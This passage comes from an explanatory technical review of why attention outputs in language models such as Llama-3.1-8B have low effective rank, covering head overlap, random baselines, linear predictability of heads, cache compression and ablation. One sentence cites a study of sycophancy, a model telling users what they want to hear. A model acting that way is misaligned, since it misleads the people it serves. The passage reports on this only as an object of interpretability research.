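The left side is the number of missing dimensions. The first term on the right counts unused dimensions within heads, and the second counts overlap between heads. The identity always holds because the rₕ cancel. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* uses the same kind of subtraction to measure how far the heads' key matrices share directions, and calls the result the overlap dimension.

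The overlap term can be split further. The difference Σrₕ − rank(Z) counts signals that heads repeat, and rank(Z) − rank(O) counts distinct signals that the output matrix merges. In the toy layer, each explanation puts both missing dimensions in a different column:

| | Rank of each head | Rank of Z | Rank of O | Unused within heads | Repeated by heads | Merged by the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
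| Duplicates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Narrow specialists | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared features | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the whole shortfall to overlap, but they assume in their derivation that every head uses all d_head of its dimensions, so the heads' dimensions add up to exactly d_head times the number of heads. Under that assumption, overlap is the only possible cause.

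Heads can also overlap in the identity without writing in the same directions. Cirrincione states that the rank of the summed output equals the dimension of all the heads' output subspaces combined, but that dimension is only an upper limit on the rank. If head 2 in the duplicates case wrote into the two idle directions instead, the heads' subspaces would fill all four dimensions without sharing any, but O would still have rank 2 because the layer carries only two signals. Low subspace overlap therefore doesn't rule out redundancy.

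#### Exact rank and effective rank

The identity holds for exact rank, which is of little use on real activations. Cirrincione argues that with generic weights and almost any input, a head's output has the highest rank that its width and input allow, however specialised the head is. Measured by exact rank, then, almost no head has unused dimensions. A narrow head in a real model has output that is weak in most of its directions, and detecting that requires a graded measure such as the effective rank.

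With effective rank, though, the terms no longer have their exact meanings. Suppose two heads carry unrelated signals, and each writes with equal strength along two directions of its own, so each has an effective rank of 2. If one head writes a hundred times more weakly than the other, the effective rank of their sum is about 2.1 instead of 4. The overlap term is then about 1.9, even though the heads share nothing. The term can even be negative if the heads' strongest directions cancel and leave many weaker ones. So for effective rank, the identity is only a rough guide to how dimensions are lost.

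### Mixtures and misleading signs

The effective dimension of Llama-3.1-8B's middle layer is 1,573 below the full 4,096. If this were an exact loss of rank, it could mean that every head leaves about 49 of its 128 dimensions unused, that about 12 of the 32 heads are complete copies of others, or that the output matrix merges 1,573 distinct signals. Because the terms of the identity add up, it could also be a combination of all three. According to *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, trained heads can specialise, combine or serve several functions while their summed contribution stays the same, so training need not settle on one arrangement.

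A single head can also fit more than one explanation. In the four-layer language model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token and also helps attend to punctuation and other boundaries in the text.

Attention heads can write into the same subspace and still do different work. Both shared-features heads in the toy layer write into the plane spanned by "mind" and "bay", but one promotes the words and the other cancels them.

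Heads can also share a role without sharing a subspace. Several heads in Bushnaq and colleagues' model attend to recent tokens, all driven by the same pair of weight components. Yet the subspaces these heads read from overlap about as much as chance would predict or slightly less, and the subspaces they write to overlap about as much as chance or slightly more. The team calls this evidence weak. Yamagiwa and colleagues found the opposite tendency in GPT-2 small. On average across the four kinds of weight matrix, a pair of heads with the same role overlapped more than a pair without a shared role about 81% of the time. Subspace overlap is therefore a clue to a head's role but can't establish it alone.

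A low-dimensional representation also may not have its own attention head. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared three forms of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The form with the most concentrated representation in the residual stream had no dedicated head and depended on heads that the other forms also used.

A head's output can also have low rank because its input does. *LimiX-2M* (2026), which concerns transformers for tabular data, shows that if the vectors entering an attention layer lie in a plane, each head's output has at most two dimensions, whatever the head's role. Low-rank input is unlikely to be the main cause in Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream is close to full rank.

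The table gives the results to expect if a whole layer followed one explanation.

| Measurement | Redundant heads | Shared features | Narrow specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of each head's output | Can be close to the head width | Can be close to the head width | Well below the head width |
| Overlap between output subspaces | Usually high, but can be low if copies write to different places | High | Low |
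| Predicting one head from the others | Accurate | Partial | Poor |
| Removing one head | Little loss once the other heads are rescaled | Damage to several functions | Loss of one function |
| Removing several heads together | Much worse than the single losses suggest | Not the sum of the single losses, and can be smaller if heads cancel | About the sum of the single losses |
| Legible roles | Possible, with several heads in the same role | Clearer for groups of heads than for single heads | One clear role per head |

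## Does the low rank arise inside heads or from overlap between them?

Attention outputs could lose dimensions inside the heads, in the output matrix W that combines them, or at both stages. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found that the concatenated head outputs Z shape the strongest directions of the attention output, while W is the main reason the weakest directions are weak. This doesn't settle whether overlap between heads causes the low rank, because W can weaken a direction even when no two heads share it.

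### Splitting the variance between Z and the output matrix

The attention output is O = ZW. Choose a direction in the residual stream and describe it by a vector e of length 1. The amount the layer writes along e is Oe, which equals Z(We). The vector v = We picks out one weighted combination of the heads' numbers, and its length shows how much W amplifies that combination. Therefore

variance of O along e = (variance of Z along v) × (length of v)².

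For example, if Z has a variance of 16 along v, and v has length 0.5, then O has a variance of 16 × 0.5² = 4 along e. O can vary little along e either because the heads' outputs vary little along v or because W shrinks that variation.

Wang and colleagues plotted both factors for the singular directions of O. Among the strongest directions, the curve for O closely follows the contribution of Z. Among the weakest, O declines mainly because W's contribution declines. They also measured the effective rank of Z in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, and took the results as further evidence that W compresses Z.

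The plot doesn't show how many of the missing dimensions are due to Z and how many are due to W. The singular directions of O are perpendicular to one another, but the matching directions v generally aren't, so the plotted contributions of Z are not its singular values.

### From the output matrix to overlapping heads

The study's three versions describe the cause of the low rank differently. The first, *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), says it is "induced by" the output matrix. The February 2026 preprint uses the weaker phrase "strongly shaped by". The ICML abstract attributes the low rank to overlap between the heads' output subspaces and doesn't mention the output matrix.

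These accounts can be compatible. W stacks one slice per head, and overlap between slices gives it some small singular values. Suppose two heads of width 1 write with equal strength in directions 30 degrees apart. Their contributions reinforce each other when their entries in Z have the same sign and largely cancel when the signs differ. The singular values of W are about 1.37 and 0.37, so if Z varies equally in both dimensions, the output has an effective rank of 1.67 instead of 2.

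But a single head of width 2, with no second head to overlap with, could have an output matrix with the same singular values if it wrote strongly in one direction and weakly in a perpendicular one. A plot of how much W amplifies each direction would look the same in both cases.

Unequal spread can therefore enter in four places:

| | Within a head | Between heads |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Some combinations of the head's numbers vary more than others | Heads' outputs are correlated |
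| Output matrix | The head's slice amplifies some combinations more than others | Heads' slices write in overlapping directions |

A head whose whole output is weak also lowers the effective rank, even if it is neither narrow nor similar to any other head.

The preprint offers overlap as an intuitive explanation and supports it with the inequality that the heads' combined output space has at most as many dimensions as their separate output spaces added together. This inequality holds whether or not the heads overlap, so it is not evidence that they do. The ICML abstract states the conclusion more firmly but gives no measurement of the angles between output subspaces.

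### How much rank would a random output matrix lose?

An untrained output matrix would already reduce the effective rank to about 80% of the maximum. To derive this figure, suppose that Z is isotropic, meaning that it varies equally in every direction. The singular values of O are then proportional to those of W. Suppose also that W is a square matrix with d rows, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. When d is large, the singular values x of such a matrix lie between 0 and 2 and follow the quarter-circle law, with density

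(1/π) √(4 − x²).

Their mean, m, is 8/(3π), or about 0.849. The singular values add up to dm, so the entropy of their shares is

entropy = log d + log m − E[x log x]/m,

where E is the average over the quarter-circle distribution. The last term works out as 2 log 2 − 4/3. Exponentiating the entropy and dividing by d gives

effective rank / d = 2e^(4/3) / (3π) ≈ 0.805.

For d = 4,096, that is about 3,300 dimensions. Chance would therefore account for about half of the 1,573 dimensions missing from Llama-3.1-8B's middle layer. The trained layer has about 770 fewer dimensions than the random baseline.

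The same distribution gives baselines for two other measures that Wang and colleagues report:

| Measure | Isotropic Z and random W | Measured attention output |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, as a share of the dimensions | 80% | About 60% |
| Share of directions needed for 99% of the variance | 77% | About 60% |
| Singular values below 1% of the largest | 1.3% | 25.3% |

The largest difference is in the number of nearly unused directions. A random matrix would have about 50 in Llama-3.1-8B, while the trained layer has about 1,000. An unusually strong top direction could inflate this count by raising the 1% threshold, but it would have to be about 20 times as strong as in the random case to explain the whole difference.

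Overlap between heads causes almost all of the loss of effective rank in the random baseline. Each head's slice is a 128-by-4,096 matrix. A random matrix of that shape has nearly equal singular values, so a single slice would have an effective rank above 127. Any two random slices share the equivalent of only 4 directions out of 128, but each head overlaps with 31 others, for a total of 31 × 4 = 124. The ICML abstract's explanation would therefore be correct even for an untrained layer. Showing that training makes heads share directions would require finding more overlap than in the random baseline.

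Matrix shape also affects the comparison with MLPs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last matrix of each MLP maps 14,336 numbers to 4,096. With isotropic input, a random matrix of that shape would give an effective rank of about 96%. So random weights would produce a gap of about 16 percentage points between attention and MLP outputs, roughly half of the 30 points that Wang and colleagues measured.

Trained heads don't produce isotropic outputs, so Z must be responsible for some of the remaining 770 dimensions. To estimate how many, one could keep the recorded Z, replace W with a random matrix, and recompute the effective rank. If it stayed close to 2,500, the trained output matrix would be adding little to the loss of rank.

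### Could heads be narrow on their own?

Cirrincione conjectures that the low rank comes from heads aligning with one another. As heads specialise, each head's output subspace would keep its full dimension, but the subspaces would turn towards one another, especially in "directional" heads. A head is directional if its attention scores are strongly asymmetric, so that the score from one token to another can be high when the score in the reverse direction is not. Cirrincione proposes testing the conjecture by checking whether more directional heads have smaller principal angles between their output subspaces.

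There are two reasons to doubt the conjecture. Whether a head is directional depends on its query and key matrices, which don't directly affect the subspace it can write to, so any link between the two would have to come from training. The paper also contains a proposition that a directional head contributes at most two dimensions to the output, which contradicts its own result that specialisation doesn't lower the exact rank of a head's output.

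Attention itself could make a head's output weak in most directions. *Mind the Gap*, a theoretical study of attention layers, identifies a "rank collapse in width" that softmax attention causes as the context gets longer, even at initialisation. If a head spreads its attention over many tokens, it produces similar averages at different positions in the text.

This happens within a single text, so it doesn't directly explain low rank in activations pooled over many texts. But averaging removes much of what changes between tokens and preserves what stays constant throughout a text, such as its language or topic. If only a few directions carry this stable information, the outputs of heads with broad attention would vary mostly along those directions. This would reduce the rank inside each head, although heads with similar broad patterns would probably also produce correlated outputs.

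In a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic describe individual heads as "high rank" and give this as one reason why heads are harder to visualise than neurons. But a neuron writes along a single direction, so a head could be high-rank by comparison and still leave many of its dimensions nearly unused.

### Overlap between query subspaces

*Flag Varieties* directly measures how much the heads in a layer overlap in the part of the residual stream they read from to compute their queries. For each pair of heads, it sums the squared cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces that their query matrices read from, then divides by the head width. A score of 1 means that the two heads read from identical subspaces. The figures below are averages over all pairs in a layer and over all layers.

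| Model | Random subspaces | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small before training | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.083 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.031 | 0.100 |

Both models have heads of width 64, so an average pair in GPT-2 small shares the equivalent of 12 directions, compared with 5.3 by chance. In Llama-3.2-1B, an average pair shares 6.4, compared with 2 by chance. The overlap exceeds chance in every layer of both trained models, and in GPT-2 small it rises from 0.149 in the first layer to 0.234 in the last. Since the untrained model matches the random baseline, the excess must come from training.

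*Flag Varieties* acknowledges that an average overlap can't show whether a few heads are copies or many heads overlap slightly. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, which makes 66 pairs. If the two heads were identical in seven or eight pairs and overlapped at the chance level in the rest, the average would be about the same as if every pair shared 12 directions.

#### The weight-decay explanation

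The study suggests that weight decay could cause the overlap. Suppose training fixes the sum of two heads' query matrices but not how the heads divide it. Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, so if two corresponding entries must add up to 2, the split 1 + 1 has a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, while 2 + 0 has a penalty of 4. The penalty is therefore smallest when the two query matrices are identical.

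The weak point is the assumption that the heads' query matrices have a fixed sum. A transformer never adds these matrices together. Each head computes its own scores and applies its own softmax, so there is no obvious reason for training to keep the sum constant. *Flag Varieties* presents the argument as a toy model and leaves open whether the mechanism operates in real attention layers.

A simpler possibility is that many heads need the same information, such as the identity of the current token, to determine where to attend. They would then read from the same directions even without weight decay. Measurements during training could help separate these explanations, but the study examined only finished models. Overlap between keys does grow during training.

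#### Why queries say little about outputs

Even a complete explanation of query overlap would not explain why attention outputs have low rank. The query matrix helps determine where a head attends, while the output matrix determines which directions it writes in. Two heads could form their queries from the same subspace, such as one encoding the current token's identity, but attend to different tokens and write in perpendicular directions. Two heads could also read from different directions and write in the same one.

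Yamagiwa and colleagues provide some evidence on output matrices by comparing the overlap scores of real heads in GPT-2 small with those of random subspaces. Scores for random pairs vary little, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Scores for real pairs of output subspaces differ clearly from this distribution, though less than scores for pairs of query subspaces do.

However, their comparison of output subspaces pools heads from the whole model, whereas only heads in the same layer can lower the rank of that layer's output. They also measured how far the overlap departs from chance with a statistic that rises whether the overlap is higher, lower, or just more variable than chance. Testing the ICML explanation requires comparing the average overlap between output subspaces within each layer with chance.

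### Overlap between layers is communication

Yamagiwa and colleagues use the Projection Kernel, which is the same sum of squared cosines without the division by head width. They used it mainly to find connections between heads in different layers, where overlap between an earlier head's output subspace and a later head's input subspaces shows that the later head can read the earlier head's output directly. It can do so only if its query, key or value matrix responds to the directions in which the earlier head writes.

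Induction, for example, takes two steps. First, a previous-token head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it. Then an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with these records. If the current token is "Mary", the induction head finds the position that recorded "Mary" as the preceding token and copies the token at that position. For this to work, the induction head's key matrix must read the directions that the previous-token head writes to.

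Yamagiwa and colleagues found this overlap in a two-layer model and in GPT-2 small. In the two-layer model, the score was large for the two pairs that joined a previous-token head to the strongest induction head, and small for all other pairs. The heads in those two pairs perform different steps of one computation. Unlike removing one of two duplicate heads, removing the previous-token head would deprive the induction head of its input.

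In GPT-2 small, the overlap between two heads' subspaces depends on which head comes first. It departs strongly from chance when the earlier head's output subspace is paired with the later head's query, key or value subspace, but stays much closer to chance when the earlier head's value subspace is paired with the later head's output subspace. Order shouldn't matter if overlap arose only because all heads use the same few directions of the residual stream. The difference is what one would expect if training had built connections that run forwards through the model, since an earlier head can't read what a later head writes.

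The Composition Score, an older measure, gives more weight to directions that the weight matrices amplify strongly, which the Projection Kernel does not. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested both measures on 36 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had linked most of these 36 to the task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The researchers ranked pairs of heads by overlap and checked whether the labelled heads came near the top. A random ranking would score about 0.25.

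| Connection from an earlier head's output | Projection Kernel | Composition Score |
|---|---|---|
| To a later head's queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| To a later head's keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| To a later head's values | 0.289 | 0.215 |

The Projection Kernel clearly beats chance for queries and keys, but only slightly for values. It also misses some known connections, including those from induction heads to the keys of heads that suppress the repeated name. The other models in the study, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, are also small, so the results may not hold for models the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

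High overlap also doesn't prove that a connection matters. Head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small overlaps with many earlier and later heads, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it attends mostly to its own position. It may relay information from earlier heads to later ones, but the residual stream already carries that information forward.

### Low-dimensional input can gain dimensions

The heads might also inherit their low rank from the residual stream. This would explain the low rank of the attention output only if a low-rank input always produced a low-rank output. A derivation in *LimiX-2M* shows that this holds for a single head but not for a layer with many heads.

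The derivation concerns a model for tables, in which each cell contains a number x. The model represents the cell by the vector xa + b, where a and b are the same for every cell. All the input vectors therefore lie on a line, and only one dimension varies. The derivation then follows these vectors through the layer:

1. A head's value matrix turns a and b into two other fixed vectors, a′ and b′, so each cell's value vector is xa′ + b′.
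2. The head averages these vectors with attention weights that add up to 1. The result at position i is μa′ + b′, where μ is the weighted average of the numbers that the head attends to from position i.
3. The output matrix maps a′ and b′ to fixed vectors in the residual stream. The head's output still varies along only one line.
4. The layer adds the heads together. Each head has its own μ and its own direction, so H heads can produce variation in H dimensions, plus a constant vector that centring removes.

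The extra dimensions arise because the heads attend to different cells. Suppose three cells contain 2, 4 and 9. One head copies the number in the current cell, and another copies the number in the next cell, wrapping around at the end. The heads produce the pairs (2, 4), (4, 9) and (9, 2), which don't lie on a line. If both heads had the same attention pattern, the two numbers in each pair would be equal, and the output would vary in only one dimension.

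If a layer's input occupies r dimensions, each head's output has at most r dimensions, but the combined output of 32 heads can have up to 32r. An input confined to 79 dimensions could in principle give Llama-3.1-8B's attention output the 2,523 dimensions that Wang and colleagues measured, though the layer's actual input is close to full rank.

Low-dimensional input is a problem in some tabular models. *LimiX-2M* reports that cutting the input to every module of TabPFN-v2, an earlier model, from 192 dimensions to 50 lowers its AUC (a classification score where 1 is perfect) only from 0.918 to 0.914. The numbers in a table enter such a model along very few directions, whereas a language model starts from a separate learned vector for every token in its vocabulary.

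In language models, the rank of the attention output doesn't follow that of the residual stream. In measurements by Wang and colleagues, the effective rank of the attention output rises from 2,351 to 2,654 between layers 7 and 23 of Llama-3.1-8B, while that of the stream stays almost constant, at 3,664 and 3,634. In their measurements of the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, the stream's effective rank is more than a third lower on code than on Chinese text, but the attention output's is nearly the same on both.

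## Do heads duplicate one another's activations?

Two heads with overlapping subspaces can use the same information, but whether they do depends on the vectors they compute from real text. In trained models, a few heads' keys predict most of the variance in another head's keys. This doesn't make the heads duplicates, because a head's attention also depends on its queries, and its output depends on its values.

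### Shared projections in BERT

In *Multi-Head Attention*, Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020) found an early sign of sharing between heads in BERT-base, a language model with 12 heads of width 64 in each layer. They multiplied each head's query matrix by its key matrix and examined the singular values of the product. They used the product because two heads can compute identical attention scores from matrices with very different entries. If one head's queries and keys are rotated copies of the other's, the rotation cancels in the dot product.

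On average, the product of a single head's query and key matrices was not low-rank. Cordonnier and colleagues then placed the 12 heads' query matrices side by side, did the same with the key matrices, and multiplied the two results. This gives the sum of the 12 heads' products, which can have rank 768, but a third of those dimensions held almost all the energy (the sum of the squared singular values). They concluded that the heads share projections, meaning many heads compute their scores from the same directions of the residual stream.

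A single head is a poor baseline for this comparison, because much of the contrast would appear even in an untrained model. If all the weights were independent Gaussian numbers, the strongest third of the dimensions would hold about half the energy in one head's product, but about 87% in the whole layer's. As with the output matrix, combining the heads makes the spectrum uneven even when the weights are random, and multiplying two such matrices makes it more uneven. "Almost all" is more than 87%, so training probably adds some sharing, but less than the comparison suggests.

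Their compression experiment is better evidence. They replaced the heads' separate query and key matrices in trained BERT models with one shared pair, and gave each head its own set of weights on the shared dimensions. With 512 shared dimensions instead of 768, the model kept its performance without further training. With 256, it needed more training, and then averaged 81.7 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 83.0 for the original. Because each head still had its own weights and could attend to different tokens, the result supports the idea that heads share features more than the idea that they duplicate one another.

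### Predicting a head's vectors by regression

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* tests for sharing in activations. The study collected the queries, keys and values of every head in Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon3-10B and OLMo-2-7B on 150 passages from C4, a collection of web text. The passages contain about 30,000 tokens in total. (A fourth model, Qwen3-32B, appears only in a later compression test.)

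For each target head, the researchers chose a reference head in the same layer or an earlier one. They used ordinary least squares to find the matrix C that best predicts the target's key from the reference's key for the same token:

target key ≈ reference key × C.

They measured the fit by R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains. They then used the references with the highest individual R² together. For keys in Llama-3.1-8B, the mean R² was 0.71 with three references and 0.76 with five. Overfitting is unlikely to explain much of the fit. Five references supply 640 numbers per token, and 640 irrelevant predictors would explain only about 2% of the variance in 30,000 independent samples.

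The study's figures for a single reference are inconsistent. One passage gives a median R² of 0.57, with 75% of pairs above 0.5, while another gives a median of about 0.50, with roughly half of all pairs above 0.5. Both describe keys in Llama-3.1-8B on C4, with no stated difference in setting. An appendix gives mean R² values of only 0.25 to 0.29 for pairs of key heads, depending on how many layers separate them. If 75% of those pairs exceeded 0.5, their mean would be at least 0.375. The higher figures may describe a selected set of pairs, such as each head's best reference.

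### Predictability grows during training

In an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the mean R² for one reference was below 0.05. The study tracked predictability during training using OLMo-2, whose developers released copies from different stages. Predictability within layers rose steadily between 1 billion and about 4 trillion training tokens.

Early in training, a head's best predictor was usually in another layer, as expected by chance, because most of the candidate heads are in other layers. After 50,000 to 100,000 training steps, it was usually in the same layer, which chance would not explain.

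The study also tracked how many directions the heads' weights shared during training, using a rank-based count called the overlap dimension. After 100 training steps, the heads in a layer shared fewer than five dimensions for each of queries, keys and values. The overlap then grew fastest for keys and more slowly for queries, while the value matrices stayed nearly orthogonal. The exact counts depend on the cut-off used to compute rank, but the ordering of keys, queries and values is probably more reliable.

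A different measurement also puts keys first, queries second and values last. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) counts the residual-stream dimensions that stand out in the weights of at least three layers. LLaMA-2-7B has 52 such dimensions for keys, 33 for queries and 1 for values. LLaMA-3-8B, which uses grouped-query attention, has 98, 87 and 44. Value matrices may therefore have more in common in newer models than the OLMo-2 result suggests.

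### Random heads could also predict one another

Training changes both the heads' weights and the residual stream they read, so comparing a trained model with an untrained one does not separate the two effects. If most of the stream's variance lies along a few directions, almost any two heads will pick up those directions, and their activations will partly predict each other even if their weights are unrelated.

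The study proves that good prediction is very unlikely with random weights, but the proof assumes isotropic inputs. Under that assumption, it implies that a reference head of width k explains about k/m of the variance, where m is the width of the stream. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 128/4,096, or about 0.03.

Trained residual streams vary much more in some directions than in others. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) found that 30 directions held 40% to 90% of the variance in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Its prompts were short lists of word pairs, so the share could be lower on ordinary text. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that, on Wikipedia text, what each layer of a Llama model adds to the stream is concentrated in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions.

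We can estimate how well random heads would predict one another from such a stream. Suppose its variances along perpendicular directions are λ₁, λ₂, …, and the references supply k numbers in total. For random weights, a standard approximation is that regression recovers a share λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the variance in direction i, where κ is chosen so that these shares add up to k. Then

R² ≈ Σ [λᵢ²/(λᵢ + κ)] / Σ λᵢ.

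If the variances are equal, this reduces to k/m, as the theorem implies. The second row of the table assumes instead that 30 directions account for half the variance and that the other half is spread equally over the remaining 4,066.

| Heads and inputs | R², one reference | R², five references |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads, isotropic inputs | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Random heads, half the variance in 30 directions | 0.40 | 0.56 |
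| Trained heads, Llama-3.1-8B keys on C4 | 0.50 or 0.57 (median) | 0.76 (mean) |

Under this assumption, uneven inputs alone would produce most of the measured predictability. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the residual stream is close to full rank. The assumed stream has an effective rank of about 3,640, in line with their measurements, because effective rank doesn't square the singular values and so gives the 30 strong directions much less weight than R² does.

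The measured overlap between heads' weights also seems too small to explain the predictability by itself. If inputs were isotropic and each weight matrix amplified all its directions equally, the R² between two heads would equal their normalised subspace overlap. The average overlaps for queries in *Flag Varieties* were only 0.10 and 0.19. Key subspaces may overlap more, but an R² of 0.5 would require several times as much overlap.

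R² also depends on the type of text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median for keys with five references rises to about 0.85. The weights are the same as on C4, so the increase must come from the inputs, probably because mathematics problems are less varied than web pages. Similarly, *ShadowKV* (2024) found that keys from different texts in Llama-3.1-8B don't strongly share a low-dimensional subspace, whereas keys from one text and its continuation do.

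Shutova, Malinovskii and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence that the common input matters in *Cache Me If You Must*. They trained linear predictors on Llama-3.2-3B and tested them on held-out text. One layer's keys predicted the next layer's keys with an R² of roughly 0.89, and keys also predicted values in the same layer well. Keys and values do different jobs, so predicting one from the other is hardly evidence of duplicate heads. Shutova and colleagues attribute both results to the residual stream, because adjacent layers read nearly the same vector, and keys and values in one layer are projections of exactly the same vector.

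A direct control would be to keep the trained model's residual streams, replace the key matrices with random ones of the same shape, and repeat the regression. If the trained heads had a higher R² than this baseline, the difference would come from how training changed their weights. Without this control, the study shows that training makes heads predictable, but not how much of the change comes from the heads' weights.

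### Rebuilding half the cache

While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* uses the regressions to halve this cache. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a small calibration set and compute R² for every pair of heads.
2. Choose half the heads as targets, so that each has several good references that are not targets themselves.
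3. Fit a linear map from the references to each target.
4. Store only the references' keys and values, and compute the targets' from them when needed.

The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Full cache | Half the heads rebuilt | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 58.5% | 54.0% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.6% | 58.1% | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7% | 45.8% | 9.9 |

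These losses are larger than they look, because guessing already scores well on multiple-choice tests. On Winogrande, where guessing scores about 50%, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 73.9% to 61.4%, losing more than half its lead over guessing. The maps also transfer poorly between some subjects. On HumanEval, a code-writing test, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 58.4% to 39.6% with maps fitted on code, and to 20.1% with maps fitted on mathematics.

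#### Keys and values

In the same instruction-tuned model, rebuilding values usually hurt performance more than rebuilding keys. With maps fitted on GSM8K, average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell from 36.8% to 34.8% when the researchers rebuilt half the keys, to 32.5% when they rebuilt half the values, and to 30.0% when they did both.

In some cases, though, rebuilding keys did more damage than rebuilding values. With maps fitted on code, rebuilding keys reduced the HumanEval score to 45.7%, compared with 49.4% for values. With maps fitted on psychology questions, rebuilding keys also did slightly more damage on average across four other subject tests.

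The usual difference between keys and values probably arises because values are harder to predict, not because the model is more sensitive to errors in them. *Quantize What Counts* (2025) concludes that keys in Llama 3.3 70B are more sensitive to rounding errors than values, because keys have larger singular values throughout the spectrum.

Rebuilding half of the values from other heads causes a moderate loss of 4.3 points, which suggests that the values are fairly predictable and also supports the common-input explanation. If value matrices were nearly orthogonal and the inputs were isotropic, other heads would predict almost nothing about a head's values, and this replacement should ruin the model. However, this argument combines results from two models, since the orthogonality result comes from OLMo-2 and the cache result from Llama-3.1-8B.

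### Predictable keys can produce different attention

A target head whose keys are rebuilt still has its own queries, so this test is much milder than removing the head. Suppose head 2's keys are an exact linear function of head 1's, so that k₂ = Mk₁ for every token, with the keys written as columns. Head 2's attention score, before scaling, is then

q₂ · k₂ = q₂ · (Mk₁) = (Mᵀq₂) · k₁.

Head 2 therefore behaves as if it used head 1's keys with a different query, Mᵀq₂. The two attention patterns match at every position only if the scores from this query and q₁ differ by the same amount for every token.

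For example, suppose the first number in each key records whether the token is a name, and the second whether it is a verb. A text consists of a name with key (1, 0), a verb with key (0, 1), and another word with key (0, 0). Both heads compute the same keys, so R² is 1 and their activations are redundant, but the heads can still have different functions. If head 1's query is (5, 0) and head 2's is (0, 5), and we ignore the scaling, head 1 gives about 99% of its attention to the name and head 2 gives about 99% to the verb.

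With uneven inputs, the keys of one random head could also predict those of another fairly well even though the two heads' attention scores are unrelated. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) includes a short proof that, for two heads with independent, zero-mean random weights, the product of their scores for any pair of tokens averages to zero over possible weights, whatever the inputs are.

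An error that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output, but a small error can matter a great deal if two tokens have nearly equal scores. In *KQ-SVD*, Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2025) derived an upper bound on how much the attention output changes when a model uses approximate keys and values. For each head, the bound depends on the error in the products of queries and keys, and on the error in the values after multiplication by the output matrix. An error in the keys that doesn't change their products with any query adds nothing to the bound, however much variance it involves, but it lowers R² as much as an error of the same size that changes which token the head attends to.

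### What the unexplained quarter could contain

An R² of 0.76 leaves 24% of the variance unexplained. Shutova and colleagues note that storing each number with one bit usually preserves about 75% of the variance, and two bits about 89%. Five reference heads therefore provide about as much information about a key as storing it at one bit per number. Shutova and colleagues stored the part that their predictors missed at low precision instead of discarding it. With about two bits per number, this shrank the cache to much less than half its size and raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity only from 6.98 to 7.03, which suggests that the unpredicted part contains information the model needs.

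Low-variance directions in a head's keys can help determine where it attends. Zhang (2026), in *SAKI-RoPE*, compressed the 128-dimensional keys in Llama-3.1-8B to 32 dimensions and checked how many of each head's 64 most-attended tokens the compressed keys still identified. When the compression kept the directions with the most key variance, the median head's keys identified 74.8% of these tokens. Taking the queries into account as well, at the same compressed size, raised this to 79.9%, and also accounting for rotary position encoding raised it to 86.1%.

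Lee and Vijayan found a similar difference in the residual stream. In three models, they altered the stream along three of its 30 strongest directions, chosen because they were closely related to the task, and the answer changed in at least 96% of trials. When they altered it by the same amount along three other directions from the 30, the answer changed in at most 25% of trials.

### Keys do not enter the output

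*HydraHead* (2026) compares what heads write instead of how they attend, by converting each head's contribution in Qwen3-1.7B into a prediction of the next token. In a middle-to-late layer, the 16 heads favoured many different tokens, and the study concludes that heads in one layer are "not redundant copies". This is evidence against identical outputs, but heads that write the same signal in different directions would also favour different tokens. Predicting one head's output from the others' by regression would detect such copies, but the linear-predictability study covers only queries, keys and values.

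Overlapping queries and redundant keys can't directly explain why attention outputs have low rank, because queries and keys affect only the attention weights. The evidence of redundancy is strongest in this part of the head and weakest for values, which the weights combine to form the output.

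## What does removing heads show?

Even if regression can predict one head's keys or values from another's, the model may still need both heads. Researchers test this by removing heads and measuring how much performance falls. Trained transformers usually perform about as well after losing almost any single head, and sometimes after losing most heads. Many papers call the removable heads redundant, but a head can be removable without having a duplicate. It may do almost nothing, later layers may make up for its loss, or the test may leave out the inputs on which it matters.

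### Three ways to remove heads

The simplest method is to ablate one head at a time, replacing its output with zeros (zero ablation), its average output over many tokens (mean ablation), or its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation).

These replacements can push the model in different directions. Suppose a head writes 3 units along some direction after a true statement and 1 unit after a false one. Replacing its output with the average, 2, removes the information about truth. Replacing it with 0 goes past the value for a false statement, so later layers receive a stronger sign of falsehood than either kind of statement normally produces. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale:

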